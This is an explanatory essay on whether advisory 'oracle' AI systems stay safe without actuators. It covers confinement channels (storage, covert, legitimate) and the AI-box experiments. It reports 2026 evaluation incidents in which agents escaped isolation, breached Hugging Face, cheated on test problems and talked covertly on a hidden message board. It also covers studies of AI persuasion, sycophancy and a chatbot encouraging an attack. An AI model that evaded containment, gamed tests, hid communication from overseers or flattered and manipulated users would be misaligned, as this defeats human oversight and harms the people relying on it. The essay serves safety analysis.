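# Advisory AI systems: whether they stay safe without actuators, and when people connect them

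## What an advisory system is and what it means to connect one

An advisory AI system only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text in reply to text) how to pay an overdue supplier. It replies with a few paragraphs recommending that she check the invoice against the order, confirm the account number, and schedule the transfer for Thursday so that payroll clears first. She follows most of this, notices that the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file, calls the supplier, and pays. If the advice had been bad, she would have had several chances to notice.

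A week later she gives the same model the login to the firm's bank account and tells it to deal with invoices as they arrive. Nobody has retrained it, so its judgments about invoices are as reliable as before. But when it outputs an amount and an account number, that output now moves money, and she learns of a mistake only afterwards, if at all.

The login is an *actuator*, which is anything that turns a system's output into an effect without a person deciding. Motors, shell commands (instructions to a computer's operating system), payments and sent messages are all actuators. *Connecting* an advisory system means giving it actuators or feeding its answers into something that acts on them automatically. The second kind of connection is easy to overlook. If the firm's payment software reads the model's answers every hour and executes any transfer it finds there, somebody has connected the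 model, even though it still only answers questions.

Connecting an advisory system takes little code, as an email exchange between Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, already showed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky sketched an oracle as a two-line program. One line computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable, because anyone can attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets to send over the internet to reach some measurable goal, such as lowering the oxygen content of the atmosphere, and sends them. The loop turns the system into an optimizer without any change to the prediction function. Developers now call such a loop a *scaffold*: ordinary program code around a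 model that feeds it inputs and turns its outputs into further calls or actions.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He wrote that his program was like Google Maps, which does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, and that connecting it is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He may have been right about cars in 2011, but giving a language model a bank login is easy.

Karnofsky called this sort of program *tool AI*, a system that computes and displays options or plans but does not carry them out. One of his objections in 2012 to the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, was that it neglected tools. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which he says that Google Maps plans routes far better than he can, but that the whole package, including the map display, has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize.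 He contrasted tools with *agents*, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human involvement. The bookkeeper used her model as a tool in the first week and as something close to an agent in the second.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The older literature calls an advisory system an *oracle*, a name the forum LessWrong, where much of the early argument took place, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Concern about confining such a system dates back to at least 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, published a piece on his AI-box experiment. In this role-play, one person plays the confined AI and tries, by text alone, to talk another into releasing it. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) cites that piece and examines methods of controlling an oracle, including physical isolation. Its abstract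 concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted strong AI systems into four types, which *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a narrow example. A genie carries out a high-level command, such as the bookkeeper's "pay this invoice", and waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range, so the bookkeeper could type "look after our suppliers" and leave the rest to it. A tool is a system not built to pursue goals. Bostrom treated the types as different approaches to the problem of control. He did not think they differ much in what they could ultimately do, since each could more or less emulate the others.

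### Agency comes in degrees

There are many arrangements between asking a model for advice and giving it a bank login. The firm could give the model a read-only view of the account. It could let the model draft each transfer and have the bookkeeper click to approve it, or let it pay anything under £200 without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent AI agents, borrows a scale that classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The bookkeeper is an approver. Formally she still decides, so the system still only advises, but it is less clear how much she is deciding by her fortieth approval of the morning.

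Researchers disagree about where on such a scale a system becomes an "agent." The traditional definition in AI, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) repeats, requires a system that perceives its surroundings through sensors, makes decisions, and acts through actuators. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects newer definitions. One requires a language model, a prompt, and a set of tools to act with. The software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, reports a usage that covers anything that interacts with the digital or physical world while producing its output.

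Whether a chat assistant with web search counts as an agent depends on the definition. In the usage that Lambert reports, an assistant that looks something up is already an agent. Staufer and colleagues require that a system have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools, so their index excludes chatbots that only retrieve and summarise web pages. Strictly speaking, web search is an actuator, though a very limited one, because the query leaves the machine without a person deciding to send it. An assistant with search is therefore not quite purely advisory.

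It is more useful to ask which components of agency a given change affects. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) wrote *The Scientist AI* for LawZero, a research organisation that aims to build safe AI by leaving agency out. The paper divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
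- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others and to favour behaviour that brings them about.
- *Intelligence* is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, which takes in learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic, on this account, to the extent that it scores high on all three.

Removing actuators lowers the affordances but leaves the other two components unchanged. A chess engine that prints its moves on a screen is just as goal-directed, and just as good at chess, as one that works a robot arm. The same is true of language models. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it so with a scaffold, instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions carried out) or reinforcement learning (training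 that reinforces outputs which score well). Commercial chat assistants have usually had both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Any goal-directedness that resulted is already present in the bookkeeper's first week, before she hands over any password.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), a paper on the theory of computation, makes a similar distinction. It counts an oracle as agentic if it has either of two capabilities. The first is access to an environment that it can inspect or change. The second is control of its own work towards a goal, which means breaking up the goal, generating intermediate queries, evaluating partial results, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. The second capability requires no outside access.

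Yudkowsky thought that a machine needs goals even to answer questions. *Superintelligence 15* reprints a passage in which he argues that finding a good answer among all possible answers means hitting a very small target, so the AI must act as a powerful optimization process just to decide how to think. He believes question-answering looks like a separate skill only because people don't notice the machinery behind their own answers. Karnofsky's two-line program represents the opposing view, and LawZero is trying to build something in the same spirit, a predictor whose training gives it no preference about consequences.

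Yudkowsky's argument establishes that any good oracle performs optimization internally, but it is weaker on whether that optimization extends to the outside world. Selecting true beliefs is different from preferring some states of the world to others, and the danger comes from the preference. His supporters connect the two through resources. More computing power makes answers more accurate, as LessWrong's account of the argument adds, so an oracle that chose its actions by their effect on its own accuracy would have a reason to use the rest of the planet's resources for computing. Whether an oracle chooses its actions that way depends on how it was trained, and disconnecting it does not settle the question.

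### Text is an action

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the survey by Staufer and colleagues, describes agents by four properties. Three are underspecification (the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how), goal-directedness and long-term planning. The fourth is *directness of impact*, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with little or no human mediation. The bank login changes this property most plainly. A chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

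An advisory system still affects the world, though less directly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent. Its actions are pieces of text. It has a narrower channel and less control than an agent with tools, but its outputs still have effects that shape its later inputs. For example, what the bookkeeper asks on Tuesday depends on what she did about Monday's answer. If the world started afresh after every reply, a system would have nothing to gain by influencing it.

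Genewein and colleagues draw an uncomfortable consequence. Take an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction errors, which sounds about as harmless as a goal can be. In a persistent world that goal still carries an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. (An incentive in this sense is a fact about which behaviour would score well. It doesn't follow that every system trained towards the goal will find that behaviour.)

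A chat assistant without tools is an agent in DeepMind's usage, while Staufer and colleagues exclude it because it merely converses. They disagree mostly about the word "agent". Neither side denies that answers have effects, or that a person stands between an advisory system's answers and most of their effects. The safety has to come from that person. Fornasiere and colleagues correctly remark that a highly intelligent, highly goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world, but nobody would build such an oracle, because answers that changed nothing would be no use.

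### Two questions, and four ways to fail

One question about advisory systems is whether withholding every means of acting keeps a very capable system safe. Another is when developers and users would supply those means, in particular once they believe the system is safe. The questions are connected because a long clean record as an adviser is the most natural reason to let a system act, yet it earned that record while people could check each answer before acting on it.

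A policy of never connecting the system can fail in four ways:

- The isolation leaks, and the system affects the world through a channel that its designers did not choose.
- Readers carry out the harm themselves, by acting on answers that are mistaken, manipulative or exactly what a malicious user wanted.
- Training rewards influence, so that the system comes to give answers which steer people or events.
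- Someone connects the system on purpose.

Harmful advice and trained-in influence can both cause damage while everyone follows the policy of keeping the system unconnected to actuators. Deliberately connecting the system ends that policy and gives it new ways to pursue the goals and use the abilities it already had.

In 2012 an oracle was a design for a machine that nobody had. The situation in 2026 is odder, because the machines exist and their makers sell them in both forms. The two agent indexes show how fast this happened. For systems released up to the end of 2024, Casper and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o as a yardstick for what to leave out: if a product had no meaningfully higher degree of agency than that chatbot, which could converse and search the web, they did not list it. A year later Staufer and colleagues put 12 "chat applications with agentic tools" among their 30 agents, ChatGPT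 Agent and Claude Code included. They also found that 24 of the 30 had launched or gained major agentic features during 2024 and 2025. (The first index had 67 entries, but the criteria changed in between, so the lower count is no sign that agents became rarer.)

Nearly all of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the three model families that also power the best-known chat assistants. The model that explains an invoice may well be the same one that pays it, with different permissions. Whether a frontier model is purely advisory therefore depends on how it is deployed. Someone leaves its tools switched off (including web search, on a strict reading), and that person or a successor can switch them on without retraining the model.

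## Isolating the system so that only its answers get out

Switching off a model's tools closes only the outputs that somebody thought to list. *Boxing* is more ambitious and means isolating a system so that it can affect the world only through one chosen channel, normally text on a screen. If the bookkeeper's firm boxed its model, she would see the replies, and no file, network request or change in the machine's workload would carry information to anyone else. The hard part is making sure that there are no other channels, a problem computer scientists were working on decades before language models existed.

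### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave the classic statement of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could run a stranger's program on private data and be sure that the program passes nothing to anyone but the customer. For example, a firm that rents a tax program has to let the program see its accounts, but wants to be certain that the program's owner doesn't get a copy.

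Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write and somebody else can read. The obvious case is a file saved in the owner's directory. A subtler one uses the mere fact that a file is open or closed as a signal for one or zero.
- *Legitimate channels* exist to pass some information out. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the amounts on the bill can carry a message. Lampson reckoned that a strict billing format could cut this to a few bits or tens of bits, and that reaching zero would take much more.
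- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information at all. A program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from the slowdowns.

A covert channel can work even when its signal is very faint, because the sender can encode the message to survive the noise. The channel may be slow, but even at one bit per second (a rate picked only for illustration), a program could send about 1,800 words of English a day.

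Total isolation, under which the confined program never calls any other program, would certainly stop all this. Lampson rejected it as impractical, since even routine operating system services, such as reading a disk or sharing the processor, can leak information. In his workable version, any program the confined one calls must be either confined too or trusted. The customer also specifies in advance what goes into each remaining channel, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic to hide the pattern. A customer who finds that overhead too high can instead accept a limit on how much leaks.

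Enforcing isolation requires a complete list of channels. Lampson thought the number was finite but surprisingly large, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained the ones he could think of. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

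The analogy with AI has limits, because Lampson's leaks all need an accomplice outside who knows where to look. A pattern in a boxed adviser's disk traffic does nothing if nobody decodes it, so covert channels look less alarming here than they do for military secrets. This reasoning fails if other copies of the same system are nearby and can decode its signals.

### Limits on the machine, its information and its motives

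Lampson's customer worried about a dishonest programmer, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2012 paper on controlling an oracle, worried about the program itself, which might be far more intelligent than the people running it. They considered physical limits on where the machine is and what it connects to, informational limits on what it learns and what it may send back, and motivational limits on what it is trying to do.

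They judged physical methods necessary but insufficient. A locked room without a network cable blocks most of Lampson's channels and should be part of any such project, but it doesn't affect the conversation, which is the reason for building an oracle.

Designers can limit what the system knows, but a system that knows little about people will be bad at advising them as well as at manipulating them. The bookkeeper's model could hardly recommend paying the supplier after payroll without knowing what payroll is and why staff mind when their paychecks bounce. Designers can instead narrow the output, for example to a yes or a no, but this gives up most of what makes the system useful.

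Motivational limits would help most if they worked, because a system that doesn't want to exploit a gap in its box is safe even when the gap exists. But anyone who could reliably give a machine harmless motives would have much less need for a box. Combining motivational limits with a box makes sense because each covers for errors in the other. This is also a fair reason to accept the three authors' conclusion that an oracle, though still dangerous, is safer than an unrestricted system. If people are wrong about an oracle's motives, it still has to get past a person before it can do damage.

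In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling machines of human-level ability or above, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) counted both confinement and oracles among the most promising approaches for the medium term. They treated confinement as an external constraint and an oracle as a matter of internal design, so by their definitions, confining an ordinary agent does not make it an oracle.

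### The AI-box experiments

If a person can release an isolated AI, containment also depends on that person refusing to do so. Yudkowsky's AI-box role-play focused on this person, whom he called the gatekeeper. Each game lasts at least two hours, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the first two games let the gatekeeper refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may not offer real money, make real threats, or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. Both sides promise never to disclose anything but the outcome. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, agreeing to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in the box. Both let him out. He later played three more games against people who offered stakes in the thousands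 of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

With only five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the AI player's chance of winning would run from about 15% to about 95%, even if the games were independent draws from a well-defined population of gatekeepers. They weren't, because Yudkowsky played the AI each time, the gatekeepers volunteered, and he stopped after two losses. No transcripts exist, so nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a stranger, or on a trained guard with a job to lose. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

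The experiment also differs from any sensible real box, in some ways that make escape easier and others that make it harder. The rules forbid the gatekeeper to leave early or talk to friends, whereas a laboratory could end the session or use a committee. They also let the AI player dictate the result of any test, so if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say he has provided one. On the other hand, the AI player was a human standing in for something supposedly much more persuasive than any human. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint also did not count as a win under the rules, though it would be enough for a real AI.

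Later players have added anecdotes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and was dissatisfied enough with Yudkowsky's rules to write his own. Another player described losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. People who win, or who lose in a way that surprises them, are presumably more likely to post about it.

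The games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no cannot be persuaded by text, since two people who held roughly that view lost. They don't provide a usable estimate of how often this would happen.

### Could a program check every answer for harm?

A program might replace people in deciding what gets out, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can do this perfectly. Their argument rests on the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

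The argument, which Alfonseca and colleagues first circulated in 2016, is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Pick any program T and input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, runs a routine that certainly harms humans.
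3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is a bare computation with no link to the outside world. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm, with T and I as its input, to the checker. If the checker reports harm, T halts. If it reports no harm, T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No procedure can, and therefore the checker cannot exist.

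Suppose, for example, that T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture implies that no such number exists, and mathematicians have tried for centuries to prove it without success. To certify this HaltHarm as harmless, the checker would have to prove the conjecture.

To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful operation available. Judging whether the machine will cause harm then includes judging arbitrary programs. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, and they conclude that no algorithm can carry out such a strategy.

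This result is stranger than the title suggests, because step 3 assumes that a computation can be perfectly isolated. The theorem rules out a filter that never errs in either direction. A filter that blocks everything is trivial to write. It is also possible in principle to write one that lets through only what it can prove harmless. That filter would refuse some harmless programs too, but this might be tolerable for an adviser.

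*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the original paper's argument is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. That argument rests on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property. But a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have proved far larger programs correct, including operating systems. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The argument also assumes that the AI can run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and designers could build one that never does.

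Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works for restricted programs, such as train scheduling, but hold that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be that restricted. The disagreement is therefore about whether a useful machine must be able to run any program. I think most computer scientists would side with CSER that it need not, since people solve hard problems without executing arbitrary programs.

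One of the 2016 paper's examples now supports the reply. The paper cites "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting, as a case where inspection fails in general, and notes that about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis. The general problem remains undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration used a computer-checked proof to settle every remaining five-state machine and confirm the known champion, which halts after 47,176,870 steps.

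Still, a proof of safety that is possible in principle may be out of reach in practice. The halting question is trivial for a language model with a cap on the length of its replies, because it always halts, but nobody can prove that its replies are harmless. A proof needs a specification, which engineers can write for an operating system. There is no agreed formal statement of "this advice will not lead its reader to do harm", and whether it is true depends on the reader. CSER itself warns that systems may remain unpredictable in practice, and calls unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

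### Test environments that were not isolated

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers found that models had reached the internet from environments meant to be closed. Both cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer has a model attack practice targets to learn how dangerous it could be.

The more serious incident happened at OpenAI in July, when models under evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The agents were largely trying to cheat by finding solutions to their test problems elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898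 problems in the evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator that investigated alongside the research group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. In Lampson's terms, the message board was a storage channel and the accomplices were other agents.

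OpenAI had warning signs in late May, when one internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Bostrom's list of control methods, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes *tripwires*, which shut a system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. OpenAI's tool raised an alarm, but staff had to decide whether to stop the evaluation.

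OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that such models can now work around technical controls unless the safeguards are adequate, and that preventing this requires both better-aligned models and better security. It promised to isolate test environments further, tighten limits on internet access, and monitor the models' reasoning more.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner had left them connected, so no model had to break out of anything. The earliest incident dated from April, and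 nobody at either company knew of the open connection until the July review. The two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised a real system and carried on, another talked itself back into believing in the simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic is properly cautious about reading a trend into three cases. It classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and concluded that test environments need the same security standards as any other system, with checks of every internet path beforehand and monitoring during the run. (Both companies halted some of their work while they investigated.)

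The models in both cases were agents with tools, not advisers. They could run code from the start, and their developers had told them to attack things. A system that only returns text has far fewer ways to probe its surroundings, but the people isolating it can still make mistakes. OpenAI's staff saw a leak and misjudged it. Anthropic and its partner each believed the system was isolated, but neither had checked well enough. A firm could make the same mistake with an adviser by leaving web search on, for example, or by forgetting that another program reads the log where the answers go.

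### What a perfect box lets through

Even if the list of channels is complete, every channel except the screen is closed, and the gatekeeper never gives in, the answer still gets out, because the box is meant to let it out. Lampson's definition makes the same exception, in that a confined program may transmit nothing to anyone except its caller.

For the bookkeeper, most of the risk lies in the exception. She can check an account number against the one on file, but if she asks for a program to automate the payments, she gets several hundred lines of code that are much harder to check. When she runs the program, it has her permissions on her computer, even though the model itself is still isolated.

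Lampson noted that a program can injure its customer by leaking data or by failing to do what it promised. Confinement addresses only leaks. He knew of no general technical remedy for bad output short of certifying the program, but he took some consolation in the fact that a dissatisfied customer has the incorrect results as evidence. That was reasonable in 1973, when a customer could check a suspicious bill by hand, but it is less reassuring when people consult a system for expertise they lack.

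## How advice causes harm through the people who follow it

Once an advisory AI has given an answer, the reader's judgment is the last safeguard. That judgment can fail because the answer is persuasive, because the reader doesn't check it, or because nobody could check it. Some readers also intend harm, and accurate advice helps them cause it.

### Persuasion

Yudkowsky's role-plays could not show how persuasive a machine would be, because a human played the machine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this directly by having language models compete with human persuaders. The experiments, first reported in June 2026, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

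In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The table shows how many more points each kind of persuader moved participants' ratings than the control chat did.

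| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead; typically some 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
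| AI models | A prompt telling them to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which topics they expected to argue best, and the top performer could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and none exceeded the models' average.

The models were more persuasive than the human debaters largely because they wrote more. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, which averaged about 37 for an unrestricted model and 12 for a slowed one. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate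 ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that it had made things up.

This suggests that capping the length and speed of a boxed system's replies is a simple defence. It is only a partial one, since a model limited to about 50 words a message still matched debaters who had trained against it. The cap can also make the system less useful, because the bookkeeper may need more than 50 words about her overdue invoice.

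In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain than the gap between the two, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

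Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading helps if the worry is a slow drift in public opinion, but it helps less with a decision made the same afternoon, since the bookkeeper doesn't get the money back when her opinion of the supplier reverts.

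The models in these experiments were prompted to argue, so the results show how well they can persuade, but not whether an adviser would try to persuade anyone unprompted. The participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers about policies or a donation of at most £1, and moving someone 13 points on a policy question is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funded the experiments, has written that there is little evidence so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale, though it expects this could change. Still, the models beat the experts at persuading people through text, which is how a boxed system communicates.

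### Following advice without checking it

An adviser rarely needs to be especially persuasive, because people come to it for advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

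By comparison, 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also reported following the model's suggestions. Both figures are self-reported, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Following good advice isn't a mistake either. Reviewers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone.

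More worryingly, people did not become more careful as the stakes rose. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Participants followed advice in the "high" and "very high" groups more than 60% of the time, and the statistical analysis found no link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. The researchers didn't assign the stakes at random, so perhaps people with serious problems also got more careful advice. Even so, participants apparently didn't hesitate more over decisions like quitting a job than over ones like trying a new recipe, as people acting as a safeguard should.

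This matters more if the advice is bad in a way that readers like. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate their users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

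The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no difference to these judgments.

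Several of the 11 models are now old, and the rates may have changed. The experiments also measured intentions over a single conversation, so nobody knows how many people didn't apologize because of the advice. Users' preference for flattery probably doesn't depend on the model, though, and it makes their ratings a poor guide to the quality of advice.

In one criminal case, a chatbot's agreement contributed to an attempted attack. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the English prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told his Replika companion chatbot in December 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted, although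 he was already intent on the plan when he told the chatbot about it. Chatbots of that period were crude by current standards, but this one could contribute to harm just by agreeing with him, without any skill in persuasion.

Professionals check machines better than this, but not perfectly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces the idea through reviews of aviation, medicine and military systems. In one of these reviews, from 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained that people check too little because their attention is limited and they direct it where they think it is needed.

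Medical trials give some idea of the size of the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in front of them. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Experts abandoned correct answers about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were worse under time pressure.

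*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial of AI-assisted lung pathology that found much less harm. Accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 observations, or 0.6%, and readers improved far more often than they got worse. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions. Readers lost accuracy by adopting an AI error in 12 observations, about one for every ten wrong predictions. Much of the safety therefore came from the AI's accuracy, and readers might have done considerably worse with a less accurate model.

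Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews trials of doctors working with AI. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In another, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well alone. So people can fail to benefit from good advice as well as accept bad advice. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that members of the public who consulted chatbots about medical decisions often didn't know what information to provide, and struggled to separate the good information from the bad in the replies.

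### When recommendations become decisions

It can be sensible to stop checking a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose each check takes the bookkeeper five minutes. If the model is wrong once in 44 answers, as the pathology system was, she spends about three hours and 40 minutes for each error she catches. If a better model is wrong once in 1,000, she spends more than 83 hours. Unless a mistake would lose the firm more than two weeks of her wages, her time is better spent on other work. A good record therefore leads people to drop the checks that would have caught the system's first serious error.

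Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes a scenario in which an AI ends up in control without escaping or being released. The people formally in charge may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify its recommendations, particularly after it has built up a reputation for being right. Acting on its recommendations becomes standard practice and challenging them becomes harder, until the AI is in effect making the decisions.

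Sotala adds that people have reasons to defer even if they still have doubts. He cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedure to the letter because nobody can then blame them for the outcome, and following an AI's recommendations would be an even better excuse. A doctor who wrongly overrules a system that is usually right is easier to blame than one who follows the system's mistake.

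His other example is a robot that detects hostile snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust the robot and fire where it points, they are arguably already carrying out its orders. Giving the robot its own gun would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. On this view, advising can become almost the same as acting without any change to the machine, much as it had by the bookkeeper's fortieth approval of the morning.

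The trials above don't test this scenario directly, because most lasted a session or a few weeks and habits take longer to form. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, more experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the model's advice, which is a hint in the scenario's favour. It could also mean that people who like following such advice use chatbots more.

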